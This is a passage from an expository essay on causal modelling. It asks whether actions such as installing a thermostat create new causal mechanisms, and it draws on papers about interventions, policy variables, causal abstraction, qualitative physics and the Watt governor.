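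*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar tries it, and B goes to 5, but A ends up fixed at 1. Sofia explains that Omar intervened on A as well. Omar tries something else, A behaves as she predicted, and she declares that she was right.

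The paper distinguishes actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations on a model. An interpretation is a rule for which actions count as which interventions. Sofia's rule applies the definition of an intervention to an action's results. An action counts as do(B = 5) if B ends up at 5, every other variable keeps its old relation to its causes, and no new dependencies appear. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every model that fits the passive observations is also correct about interventions, so no experiment could refute such a model.

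The tenant's log shows how bad this is, because it also fits the equation in which the heater does nothing. Suppose the landlord fixes the heater at 5 kW on random days, and the room averages four degrees warmer than that equation predicts. Under Sofia's rule, someone who believes the heater does nothing can correctly reply that the relation between T and O has changed, so the landlord must have done something besides setting H.

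It turns out to be hard to find a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that all sound reasonable:

- An action that produces exactly the result of some intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
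- An action that creates a new dependence doesn't count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four requirements gives the same answer as Sofia's for every action that affects the variables. The last requirement is why the landlord's model is not at fault. With the thermostat in place, the heater's output falls by four ninths of a kilowatt for each degree of warming outdoors, but O and H are unrelated in the graph. So installing the thermostat is not an intervention, whatever happens to T.

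Dropping that requirement would let some mechanism-creating actions count as evidence. In the paper's example, Y depends on X, and a third variable Z is unrelated to both. An action then halves the influence of X on Y and makes Y depend on Z as well. The relationship between X and Y alone matches what the model predicts for an intervention that halves X's influence. But Y now also varies with Z, which the model rules out, so the model fails the test. This change helps only to a limited extent, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables rules out no dependence. The paper shows that any such model would remain irrefutable if it fits the observations.

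Giving up one of the other requirements works better. For example, we can count any action that gives a variable the right values as an intervention on that variable, even if the action also changes something else. The paper applies this to a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. In its invented data, one type of cholesterol (LDL) adds two points to a disease score per unit and the other type (HDL) subtracts one. A model that includes only the total, and fits the records, predicts half a point per unit. Raising everyone's LDL by one unit raises the score by two points, so the model is wrong. Under Sofia's rule, this result would not have counted against the model. But the stricter test may also reject sensible models when many different actions are available, because at least one of them is likely to have side effects.

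So "that wasn't an intervention" is a fair defence of a model only if someone has said beforehand which actions count as interventions. The landlord can easily do this by declaring that turning the dial counts and electrical work doesn't. Experiments with the dial could then refute the model, but the model would not cover thermostats.

### Starting from the actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, try to avoid this circularity by defining actions before the causal graph. They imagine a sealed box with meters and knobs. To check whether the third knob acts only on the third meter's variable, one would have to know which other meters that variable affects, which requires the graph one is trying to discover. They therefore start with a set of elementary actions and define the causal graph as the one in which each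 elementary action changes the mechanism of a single variable.

With two variables, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, applies this definition to a cigarette machine. By the definition, the number of packets sold in a day causes the day's takings, because persuading some smokers not to buy changes both totals, while a slight change in price alters only the takings. The way the machine works suggests the opposite direction, since each packet comes out because someone put money in.

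The direction of causation can also reverse. Suppose a hutch holds ten rabbits, each of which eats 200 grams a day if it can. With 3 kilograms of food, adding two rabbits raises the total eaten from 2 to 2.4 kilograms, and each rabbit still eats 200 grams. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the amount per rabbit causes the total. With only 1.5 kilograms, adding two rabbits leaves the total unchanged and cuts the amount per rabbit from 150 to 125 grams, so the total causes the amount per rabbit. Halving the food supply therefore reverses the causal arrow, much as the pin did in the cylinder.

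Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept this because they think causal relations of this abstract kind depend on how an outside agent can act on the system. But it means that the choice of which actions count as elementary matters a great deal. Jørgensen and colleagues, who also consider a rule that favours simple actions, illustrate this with a small game. A player picks one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the three on the left win, so going left appears from the records to win two times in three. That is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three at random. But if the simplest way is the shortest walk, going left always leads to the losing position.

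They also object that Janzing and Garrido Mejia require at least one elementary action for every variable. A doctor may have a good model of how a treatment affects patients even though nobody can alter how the body responds to it. In fact, the doctor can rely on the model because nobody can alter that response.

The landlord's original graph passes if the only elementary actions are turning the dial and opening a window, but it fails if fitting a thermostat is also one, because that action makes the heater's output vary with the weather. A graph with an extra arrow from O to H that has no effect while the timer controls the heater would pass. But to draw that arrow in advance, the landlord would already have to know that someone might install a thermostat.

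## Adding a variable that stands for the action

Suppose the landlord hears a week in advance that the electrician is coming. There is then time to put the visit into the model by adding a policy variable P, an on/off variable that is 0 while the timer runs the heater and 1 once the thermostat does. The heater's equation becomes

H = (1 − P) × (the timer's setting) + P × 4(20 − T).

When P is 0, this equation becomes the timer's, and when P is 1, it becomes the thermostat's. The equations for O and T don't change. Installing the thermostat is now do(P = 1), an ordinary do-intervention on a variable in the model. On an odd date with 8 degrees outside, it raises the room's temperature from 14 degrees to about 18.7.

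The argument that no do-intervention can add an arrow still holds once P is added to the model. But do(P = 1) doesn't need to add one, because the expanded graph already has an arrow from T to H, which has no effect while P is 0. The same method works for every action whose results someone can write as equations. It doesn't explain where the landlord gets the formula 4(20 − T).

### Building an expanded model

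To build an expanded model, we take each equation that the action will change, write the new version next to the old one, and let P switch between them. We also add any new variables the action brings in, and give them an idle value while P is 0. For example, before a carbon market opens, the permit price has the value "none" and a factory's emissions don't depend on it. Setting P to 1 switches both variables to the market's equations. An expanded model can therefore express the founding of a market, which mechanism replacement could not do with the original variables. We can write these equations without having seen P change or knowing how likely it is to change.

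P can also adjust a single number inside an equation, which is useful when an action changes a feature of a whole system. Imagine a district where a family living D kilometres from the nearest clinic visits it 6 − 0.5D times a year. A bus service would make distance matter less, so the expanded equation might be

visits = 6 − (0.5 − 0.4P)D.

A family ten kilometres away goes once a year without the buses and five times with them. P is a moderator here, a variable that changes how strongly another one acts. A coefficient of zero means there is no arrow, so an action that raises a coefficient from zero adds a dependence.

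*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* applies this way of thinking to a tumour made of two types of cell. If the types don't interact, the volume V of the more aggressive type grows at the rate rV(1 − V/K), where r sets the speed and K is the volume at which growth stops. In the example, a treatment at time 10 removes about 60 per cent of these cells, returning V to its value at time 0. The cells then regrow along the same curve, ten time units late, and end up at the same volume.

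Removing cells only changes a variable's current value. To change the value V settles at, a treatment could alter K or make the other cell type interfere with V's growth. If Q is the volume of the other type, the growth rate becomes rV(1 − (V + γQ)/K), and the treatment raises γ from zero. The paper treats such coefficients as variables outside the causal graph that a treatment can still change.

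### Two models that agree until the switch is on

Representing an action is much easier than predicting its effect, as two small models show. Each has variables X, W and Y, a policy variable P, and a noise term U that averages zero whatever values the other variables take. X and W are each 0 or 1 at random. The models differ in one sign:

- Model A: Y = 2X + U + 3PW
- Model B: Y = 2X + U − 3PW

While P is 0, the last term vanishes, so both models have Y = 2X + U and all their equations match. They therefore produce the same records, however long, and the same results for every experiment on X, W and Y. After someone switches P to 1, Y averages 2 + 3 = 5 in model A and 2 − 3 = −1 in model B when X and W are both 1.

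Any method of predicting this from what happened while P was 0 has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. That answer will be off by at least 3 in one of them. The error could be far larger, since the models would still agree at P = 0 if 300 replaced 3. In fact, one could add P × g(X, W) to the equation for Y, with any function g, and the model would still fit everything seen at P = 0.

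This failure of identification is worse than the one in the tenant's log, which the landlord's coin tosses could resolve. Here, someone could choose X and W by coin toss for years and still not know whether A or B is correct. They also couldn't extrapolate, as the landlord did from 1 and 3 kW to 5 kW, because P has only two values and only one of them has ever occurred.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a similar pair of models for a story from colonial India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, local people breed cobras to collect it, and many of the snakes escape. In both the governor's model and the true model, people hunt snakes if there is a bounty, and hunting reduces the snake population by 1. In the true model, people also breed snakes if there is a bounty, which adds 2. Both models give a population of 1 without the bounty. With the bounty,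 the governor expects a population of 0, but the true model gives 2.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a tribe that performs a ritual every morning, convinced that otherwise the sun would not rise. Unlike the governor, the tribe never finds out that it is wrong, because it never skips the ritual and every sunrise fits the belief. A landlord who is sure that a thermostat would set fire to the house is in much the same position.

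### What would close the gap

The most direct remedy is to get some data with P = 1. In the example, a modest number of observations at X = W = 1 would distinguish an average of 5 from an average of −1, unless the noise is very large. A council could try a policy in one district first, or look at a town that already has it. The council would then have to assume that the equation for Y is the same in both places.

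Knowledge of the new mechanism can also help. If theory or engineering shows that W cannot reduce Y, that rules out model B, although the coefficient could still be 3 or 300. Economists studying new institutions often get the missing equation from a theory of what people want. The landlord knows more than most, because the thermostat's manual gives the rule H = 4(20 − T).

Prediction is even easier if the people acting choose the new equation and their action doesn't change the other equations. *General Identification of Dynamic Treatment Regimes Under Interference* (2020) considers policies that replace an equation and add an arrow. In its example, an election candidate adopts a new strategy for responding to a rival's characteristics. Because the candidate chose the new equation, they know it before acting on it. If the other equations still hold, they predict how everyone else will respond.

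Lange and Kording write this assumption as a product. After someone replaces one variable's mechanism, the joint probability of all the variables is a new term for that variable multiplied by the old terms for all the others. In models A and B, P acts on the equation for Y, which nobody chose. If P could change only the equation for X, for example by making X copy W, Y = 2X + U would still hold and Y would average 2W.

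Sometimes we can predict the effects of an action that nobody has ever taken. *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding* (2023) considers an exposure that nobody can modify, with chronic pain as its running example. It adds an "intervening variable" that always equals the exposure in the recorded data but that a policy could change separately.

Suppose a patient's file contains a note about chronic pain if and only if the patient has it, and doctors rely partly on this note when prescribing a risky drug. They give the drug to 60 per cent of patients with the note and 10 per cent of the others. Among patients in pain, 10 per cent of those on the drug come to harm, as do 5 per cent of the rest, so 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 per cent of patients in pain come to harm overall. If a new policy left the note out of the files, patients would have chronic pain without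 the note for the first time. Doctors would then prescribe the drug to only 10 per cent of these patients, and the share who come to harm would fall to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the note affects patients only through the drug, and that patients in pain who get the drug don't differ in some hidden way from those who don't. It also assumes that doctors will keep treating a file without a note as they do now, even once they know about the policy. The records alone can't establish any of this. But if the assumptions are right, the policy only combines equations that were already operating, unlike the term 3PW, which had never operated.

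### Listing every action in advance

If the model lacks a variable for the action, one could try to list every possible action beforehand and give each its own policy variable. A complete list of models exists when the set of variables is fixed and each variable has finitely many values. Halpern and colleagues use such a list, consisting of every loop-free model over the given variables. These lists are finite but enormous. With ten yes/no variables, each can depend on the other nine, which have 512 combinations of values, so each variable has 2^512 possible equations, a number with 155 digits.

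A bigger computer would not solve the problem, because a complete list of models includes A, B and everything in between. To get a prediction from the list, someone has to give each model a probability. Equal weights on A and B give 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2 when X and W are both 1. This is also the prediction for doing nothing, and it is wrong in both models. Data from P = 0 will never shift the weights, because both models fit those data equally well.

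Halpern and colleagues also give their agents fallback beliefs, which an agent adopts when the evidence contradicts everything it thought possible. The governor, who was certain of the wrong model, switches to the right one after seeing the snakes multiply and withdraws the bounty. But this works because they made the true model the governor's fallback, and because snake breeding was already on the master list. A list drawn up before anyone had thought of tradable permits would not include a permit price.

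Even a good list can go out of date. Once the thermostat is in, a tenant who dislikes its clicking may start bypassing it whenever the room is warm, so that P comes to depend on T. The expanded model has no equation for this dependence, so relative to that model the tenant has created a new mechanism. The landlord can add a second policy variable for the tenant's habit, but a later action may create another mechanism that the model lacks.

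An agent who knows that the list is incomplete can at least allow for surprises. Halpern and colleagues let such an agent assign each action *a* a probability ξ(a) of leading to something inexplicable, and use a single number v* for the value of having one's view of the world overturned. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its expected value under the known models).

Having the bounty should be worth −1 in the governor's units, and having none is worth −2. Suppose the governor thinks the bounty has a 30 per cent chance of causing a surprise, and that a surprise would be worth v* = −6. Leaving aside later periods, which the full formula includes, the bounty is then worth 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × (−1) = −2.5. If doing nothing carries no risk of a surprise, the governor should not offer the bounty. If v* were 0, the bounty would be worth −0.7 and the governor should offer it.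 This is a sensible way to act on a vague suspicion, but the 30 per cent and v* are both the governor's guesses, and neither contains any information about snake breeding.

### Modelling how the graph changes

A policy variable suits an action that someone takes once, from outside the system. *Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) proposes meta-causal models for systems whose causal relations switch back and forth as they run. These models describe how the causal graph itself changes.

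A meta-causal model starts with a rule that assigns a type to each variable's influence on every other variable. The types could be "present" and "absent", or "positive", "negative" and "absent". A meta-causal state is a table of the types for every pair of variables. In the room, the influence of T on H is absent under the timer and negative under the thermostat, so the two setups are different states. The whole model is a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the condition of the surroundings. The electrician's visit moves the room from the first state to the second.

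Types can distinguish states that have the same arrows. In a game of tag, each player's position depends on the other's, whoever is chasing. When A catches B, the graph stays the same, but the influence of B's position on A's changes from "chasing" to "escaping". An observer who knows the rules can tell which state the game is in by checking whether A is moving towards B.

The paper's opening example is closer to the thermostat. Agent A follows agent B around, so an ordinary causal model has an arrow from B's position to A's. The arrow exists only because A's policy is to follow B, and it would vanish if A decided to stand still. Willig and colleagues therefore treat the policy as the root cause of A's position at the meta level, although they accept that tracing A's position to B's is also valid. They acknowledge that one could also find the policy's effect in the ordinary way, by comparing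 where A would be under each policy. An expanded model with a variable for A's policy would allow this comparison.

They think meta-causal models have an advantage when two locks hold a door shut. Opening one lock leaves the door closed, so comparing outcomes shows no effect. In a meta-causal model, opening the first lock already changes the state, because whether the door opens now depends only on the second lock. But an ordinary model can express this too, with an equation in which the door opens only if both locks are open. That equation implies that opening the second lock will open the door only if the first is already open.

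A policy variable fits less well in their model of stress. The model uses a single equation to calculate a person's next stress level from the current level and any outside pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stress reinforces itself above roughly 0.5 and fades below that. Without outside pressure, a person at 0.3 drops to about 0.03 at the next step. One outside stressor of 0.6 instead raises that person to about 0.74, and then to 0.96 after the stressor has gone.

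The influence of stress on itself has changed from suppressing to reinforcing, but the equation for stress is the same. So nobody can set the type of influence separately, because calling it "suppressing" while stress is at 0.74 would contradict the equation. Willig and colleagues prove that a meta-causal model reduces to an ordinary one with an added variable if the system never moves from one state to another as it runs. The timer and the thermostat meet this condition as long as nobody rewires the heater. The stressor doesn't create a mechanism in the sense used here, since the old equation already covers both types of influence.

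To use a meta-causal model, someone has to identify its states. Willig and colleagues tested a first step, counting the mechanisms that generated a set of unlabelled data. Each dataset had two variables, X and Y, and between one and four linear mechanisms, with about 500 points from each mechanism. A mechanism could run from X to Y or from Y to X, and its slope, intercept and amount of noise were random.

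For each candidate number of mechanisms, the program drew lines through random pairs of points, assigned the data to the lines, refitted them and repeated this, with many fresh starts. It then checked whether the scatter around every line had the same shape as the noise the researchers had added. It accepted the smallest number that passed and gave no answer if none did. The results for 100 datasets of each kind, with equally common mechanisms, were:

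| Mechanisms in the data | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 92 |

The program was right in 164 of the 197 cases in which it gave an answer, or about 83 per cent, but it rarely gave one when there were four mechanisms. When some mechanisms were up to 20 per cent more or less common than average, it was right on only 13 of the 100 datasets with three mechanisms. The program was also given the shape of the noise in advance, which made the task easier. Willig and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave discovering states in larger graphs to future work.

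Even a perfect version of this program could not detect a mechanism that has never operated, since a line shows up in the data only if it has produced some of the points. The correct count for the heater's records under the timer is one, whatever the electrician is about to install. The landlord could add a second state by hand, in which the influence of T on H is "negative". But H = 4(20 − T) and H = 0.4(20 − T) both fit that description, and on an 8-degree day they give room temperatures of 18.7 and 13.3. Willig and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, an equation cannot be recovered from its type.

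### Going straight from interventions to outcomes

*Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) introduces generalised structural-equation models, in which equations are optional. Such a model is a function that takes the background circumstances and an intervention, and returns the set of possible outcomes. The modeller also lists which interventions the model allows. The only restriction on the function is that if an intervention sets a variable to a value, the variable has that value in every outcome. Every ordinary causal model is a special case, whose outcomes are the solutions to its equations.

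They illustrate the extra freedom with a shell game. There is a dollar under the first of two shells. Suzy turns one over, the house then turns over the other, and she wins the dollar if she picked the first. Whichever she picks, both shells end up turned over, so no equation can give her winnings from the state of the shells. A generalised model lists the two results, a dollar for turning the first shell and nothing for turning the second.

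Peters and Halpern point out that an ordinary model can also describe the game if it has an extra variable for Suzy's choice. They consider that variable redundant because the intervention already describes what she did. So in this example, an ordinary model with the extra variable contains the same information as a generalised model.

These models are mainly meant to handle infinitely many variables, which arise when a system changes continuously and has a separate variable for each moment. One of the paper's examples is a circuit whose capacitor breaks if its charge goes above 6, which will happen shortly after time 4. Grounding the capacitor at time 4 resets the charge to zero for an instant, but the current keeps flowing and the charge later passes 6 anyway. Opening the circuit from time 3 to time 4 stops the current, after which the charge stays close to 4.

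A generalised model can also give the right answer for the gas cylinder by listing 1.33 atmospheres as the pressure after someone pins the piston and heats the bath. Peters and Halpern prove that generalised models are exactly as expressive as causal constraints models, which work like Blom and Mooij's equations with their lists of interventions.

In general, these models have no causal graph, so methods that rely on one no longer apply. These include the do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a graph and observational data. Peters and Halpern think this loss is worth accepting for generality, but it is serious for anyone trying to predict something new. The equation T = O + 2H covers every setting of the heater, so records at 1 and 3 kW can be used to predict the outcome at 5 kW. If a generalised model has no equations behind it, the outcome at 5 kW is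 a separate entry that the entries for 1 and 3 kW don't constrain. The circuit model avoids this problem only because its differential equations generate all the entries.

Interventions in a generalised model are still assignments of values to listed variables. Fitting a thermostat becomes one only when someone adds a variable P for it, and the entry for do(P = 1) could then contain any outcome in which P is 1. When Models A and B are rewritten in this form, their entries match for every intervention that leaves P at 0 but differ for do(P = 1). To fill in that entry before the electrician arrives, the landlord needs to know something about how thermostats work.

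## Predicting a new device from its known parts

Someone who knows physics might say that the landlord's trouble comes from using only three variables. The metal and plastic in a thermostat obeyed the same laws in the electrician's van as they do on the wall, so a detailed enough model should need no new equation. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Everything in the house consists of particles, and the laws governing them hold whatever anyone does.
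2. Installing a device only moves particles around.
3. So in a model with variables for every particle, installing a device changes the values of variables and adds no equation.
4. So actions create mechanisms only relative to models that leave out detail.

If the premises are true, so is the last line, and the definition of a mechanism-creating action already allows for it by referring to a stated model. But that doesn't mean anyone can predict what the thermostat will do. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) point out in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* that a litre of gas contains about 10^22 particles. A particle-level model of the air in a 40-cubic-metre room would need about 4 × 10^26 sets of variables, and the walls, the wiring and the electrician would add more.

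The landlord would also have to know which values to set. The atoms in a thermostat could form an enormous number of objects, nearly all of them useless. Someone who can pick out the arrangements that work as thermostats already knows how thermostats work.

The argument also does not show that anyone knows how the parts will behave in a new arrangement. Engineers calculate with equations for springs, valves and heaters, and rarely with the laws of particles. Those equations have been tested only under certain conditions and can fail outside them, as Hooke's law does.

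### Which detailed changes a coarse model covers

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a finer one. Rubenstein and colleagues compare two ways of predicting the coarse result of a fine-grained intervention. One is to calculate the result in the fine model and then summarise it. The other is to find the corresponding do-intervention in the coarse model and calculate its result there. The coarse model counts as a correct summary if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention on an agreed list.

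For example, a coarse model of a house with two heaters may contain only their average output and the average temperature. This model is correct if a kilowatt from either heater raises the average temperature by the same amount. If one heater stands under a draughty window, the same average output can produce different average temperatures, and the model fails.

Some fine-grained interventions have no counterpart in the coarse model. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) imagine 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, each group's total vote and the winner. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total. But if someone makes just one member vote yes, the total could still be anything from 1 to 33. No do-intervention on the coarse variables matches that intervention,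 so Beckers and Halpern leave the correspondence undefined.

Installing a thermostat has the same status in the landlord's model. Rubenstein and colleagues note that a do-intervention always holds at least one variable constant, so a change that lets every coarse variable vary can't correspond to one. With the electrician's thermostat installed, the outdoor temperature, the indoor temperature and the heater's output all vary. The thermostat that brings the room to exactly 20 degrees does hold T constant, but it doesn't correspond to do(T = 20), because under do(T = 20) the heater would stay on its timer, whereas with the thermostat its output follows the weather.

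A fine-grained change can also seem to correspond to doing nothing. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its speed, height and mass in the fine model, and by its kinetic and potential energy in the coarse one. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so under their rule it corresponds to doing nothing. Yet doubling the mass doubles both energies. They repair the abstraction by disallowing interventions that change only the mass, much as the landlord could rule out electrical work.

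Even everyday changes may not be well defined. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example in which X₁ causes Y₁, but Y₂ causes X₂. Raising the average of the two X's changes the average of the two Y's if someone does it by raising X₁, but not if they do it by raising X₂. They think many of the coarse variables people talk about in real life have this defect.

Later work lets more kinds of coarse change count as a match. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) includes interventions that alter an equation without fixing its variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the condition of Rubenstein and colleagues to operations that rewrite equations more generally, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls for a theory that covers general interventions. In a framework like this, installing a thermostat can correspond to replacing the timer's equation with H = 4(20 −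 T). But establishing that correspondence requires first working out what the thermostat does in the fine model, which is what the landlord wanted to know.

### Actions before interventions

In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) starts with actions and then asks which qualify as interventions. The theory is meant for robots, which have motors and cameras but no ready-made list of causal variables. In the theory, an action is a function that maps each possible state of the whole system to the state the action would produce. A process then runs by itself and leads to an outcome.

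In Cohen's example, a robot arm sets up dominoes, then pushes one to start them falling. Suppose domino 4 stands right behind domino 3. If 3 falls, so does 4, and this remains true if the robot removes domino 1 or pushes a different domino first. For Cohen, a mechanism is a rule like this one, which still predicts the outcome after many further actions. "If 1 falls, so does 4" is a weaker rule, because it fails if the robot removes domino 2. Pushing a later domino backwards can reverse many arrows in the causal graph at once, so no single graph covers everything the robot might do.

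An action is a surgical intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Installing a thermostat can be surgical even though it isn't a do-intervention, because it replaces the timer's rule for the heater and the equation T = O + 2H still holds. If the electrician also leaves a hole in the outside wall, the equation for T changes too, and the installation is no longer surgical.

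Cohen accepts one point from the argument from particles, that strictly speaking a mechanism changes only in the agent's model, because the underlying system isn't itself divided into variables for a mechanism to connect. This makes precise the idea that mechanism creation is relative to a model.

Cohen's paper gives the landlord less help with prediction. A robot can learn what an action does by performing it, but the landlord wants to know before the electrician arrives. Cohen mentions that people can ask what would happen to the tides if someone removed the moon, even though nobody knows how to remove it. The paper leaves open which such actions a model should include. Cohen also shows how to translate an ordinary causal model into the new framework by giving each variable a slot for its current mechanism, which can hold either its original equation or a fixed value. The heater's slot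 could therefore hold the timer's equation or "5 kW", but someone would have to add 4(20 − T) to the options.

### Putting two measured parts together

Engineers usually work at a level between the landlord's three variables and the particles. They measure each part separately and calculate what the parts will do together.

The landlord has already measured how the room responds to the heater, T = O + 2H. The thermostat's manufacturer can put the sensor in a box at a known temperature and record the output it signals, which is nothing at 20 degrees, 4 kW at 19 and 8 kW at 18. Neither has seen this thermostat in this room, but if both equations hold at once, the room settles at (O + 160)/9, or 18.7 degrees on an 8-degree day. The landlord can predict this dependence, which has never existed in the house, because the thermostat's rule has already operated on a test bench, unlike the term 3PW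 in model A.

This method assumes that the parts affect each other only through the connections included in the calculation. Suppose the electrician mounts the sensor above the heater, where each kilowatt of heat makes the sensor half a degree warmer than the rest of the room. The heater's output is then H = 4(20 − T − 0.5H), which simplifies to H = 4(20 − T)/3. On the 8-degree day the room settles at 16.7 degrees, two degrees colder than predicted, although the sensor, the switch and the heater all work correctly.

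The method also assumes that each part keeps behaving as it did in the tests. The landlord has never run the heater above 5 kW. Suppose it can't produce more than 7 kW. At 0 degrees outside, the two equations predict a heater output of 8.9 kW and a room temperature of 17.8 degrees, but the heater stays at 7 kW, so the room reaches only 14 degrees.

| Outdoors (°C) | Heater output required (kW) | Predicted indoors (°C) | Actual indoors (°C) |
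|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| −10 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 4.0 |

The predictions are correct for outdoor temperatures down to 4.25 degrees. Below that, the heater runs at full power, and each further one-degree drop outdoors lowers the indoor temperature by one degree. The thermostat no longer regulates the temperature, and the room behaves exactly as it would under do(H = 7).

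A careful landlord could have foreseen the danger. The calculation gives both the room's temperature and the heater output needed to maintain it, and that output exceeds the tested 5 kW whenever it is colder than 8.75 degrees outside. So the landlord can work out which predictions rest on tests and which extrapolate. The calculation gives no such warning about the misplaced sensor, because neither equation includes the sensor's location.

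### Describing a part without assuming the whole

The equation H = 4(20 − T) was wrong from the start because it uses the thermostat's signal, which the manufacturer measured, as the heater's heat output. A better description has one equation for the signal and another for the heater, which follows the signal up to some limit. Writing them separately gives a reason to ask what the limit is.

In *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, Brown and de Kleer (1984) wanted to derive a device's behaviour from its components and connections. They proposed a rule called "no function in structure", which says that the laws for a part must not presume that the whole device works. Their example is a light switch. Current flows through a switch only if the switch is closed and there is a voltage to drive the current. A law saying that current flows whenever the switch is on breaks the rule, because it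 assumes that the rest of the circuit supplies the voltage. If two switches are wired in series and one is open, no current flows through the closed one.

Without such a rule, a modeller can put the answer into the description of the parts and then appear to derive it. For example, "A thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees" assumes a strong enough heater and reasonably well-insulated walls. "A thermostat signals for four kilowatts per degree below 20" describes only the thermostat, so it can be true even of one that hasn't been installed.

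Brown and de Kleer's program, ENVISION, used one library of component descriptions for every device, and they report running it successfully on hundreds of examples, including electronic, hydraulic and acoustic ones. Its equations recorded only whether each quantity was rising, falling or steady, which can be enough to predict something useful about a new device. Suppose it gets colder outside and the heater is below its limit. If the room did not cool, the thermostat would not increase the heat, and the cold would then cool the room, which is a contradiction. So the room must cool somewhat and the heater must produce more heat, whether the thermostat adds 4 kW per degree or 0.4.

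A heater at its limit counts as a separate state with its own equations, and someone has to know about it to include it. When the directions of change allowed several behaviours, ENVISION listed them all. Brown and de Kleer counted a prediction as correct only if the list included the real device's behaviour.

They admit that nobody can follow their rule exactly, because every description of a device makes assumptions that could be wrong for some behaviour of interest. They say this is true even of a complete set of engineering drawings or the positions of all the molecules, which is another problem for the hope that finer detail would settle everything. Their compromise is to allow only assumptions that are reasonable for a whole class of devices, such as ignoring turbulence in hydraulic valves, and to write them down. An engineer can then check the list when a device does something unexpected,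 for instance because two wires that run close together influence each other in ways that an ordinary circuit diagram leaves out.

Dividing a system into parts may also be the wrong way to describe it. In *QP Theory 12yr retrospective*, Forbus recalls that describing systems part by part suited electronics but seemed unnatural for steam plants, where the important physical processes cross the boundaries between components. The heat that reaches the badly placed sensor is a small example, since neither the heater's specification nor the thermostat's includes it.

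### What a steam governor does

A steam engine that drives several looms slows down when workers attach another one, unless someone lets in more steam. The Watt governor adjusts the steam automatically. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

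Textbooks commonly describe the governor as keeping the engine's speed constant. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, shows that this is wrong, using equations that the textbooks themselves contain. A simplified version needs three of them, with ω for the engine's speed, θ for the angle of the arms from the vertical, S for the turning force (torque) from the steam and L for the opposing torque from the looms:

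- The spinning arms settle where cos θ = k/ω², with k a constant that depends on gravity and the length of the arms.
- The valve gives S = a cos θ, so it closes as the arms rise towards the horizontal.
- The engine speeds up if S is greater than L and slows down if S is less.

The first two equations give S = ak/ω². The speed stops changing only when S = L, so it settles at ω = √(ak/L). If the engine runs at 100 turns a minute under a load of 10 units, it will run at about 91 under a load of 12.1. If the valve were fixed, the steam could not meet the extra load, and in this model the engine would slow down until it stopped.

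Weinberger points out that a governor couldn't work if it held the speed perfectly constant. The angle of the arms depends on the speed and sets the valve, so the engine can get more steam only by running more slowly. Similarly, the thermostat with H = 4(20 − T) produces heat only when the room is below 20 degrees. To hold a quantity exactly constant, a controller has to add up its past errors, as a car's cruise control does. Controllers that could do this did not appear until the 1920s.

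The governor makes the supply of steam match the load. In the example, both rise by 21 per cent. The settled system has an arrow from L to S that didn't exist when the valve was fixed, and this arrow exists only if the speed is free to change. If someone held the speed constant by other means, the arms would stay at one angle and the steam would no longer follow the load. Weinberger concludes that intervening on a variable can be incompatible with controlling a system. Here, a do-intervention that fixed the speed, which the governor is supposed to keep constant, would remove the mechanism the engineer had created.

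The derivation uses only the behaviour of a rotating pendulum, a valve and a turning engine. It also follows Brown and de Kleer's rule against describing a device by its purpose, which "keeps the speed constant" breaks. But the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of governors only in 1868, when they had been regulating engines for decades. Weinberger says that the literature on causal inference offers no guidance on building systems with new causal relationships, and that engineers manage with a fair amount of tinkering. They try a simple model, see how well it works and adjust it. Weinberger's own models show which variables have to remain free for a device to work, provided someone already has equations for its parts.

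### Arrangements and shields

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives a more general account of what such predictions depend on. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, she defines a nomological machine as a stable enough arrangement of parts with stable enough capacities, which behaves regularly when it operates repeatedly in a suitable environment. According to Cartwright, laws of nature, meaning regular connections between measurable properties, hold only where such a machine exists. The planetary system is a natural example. Planets follow Kepler's ellipses because of the way the sun and a planet attract each other, as long as nothing else disturbs them much.

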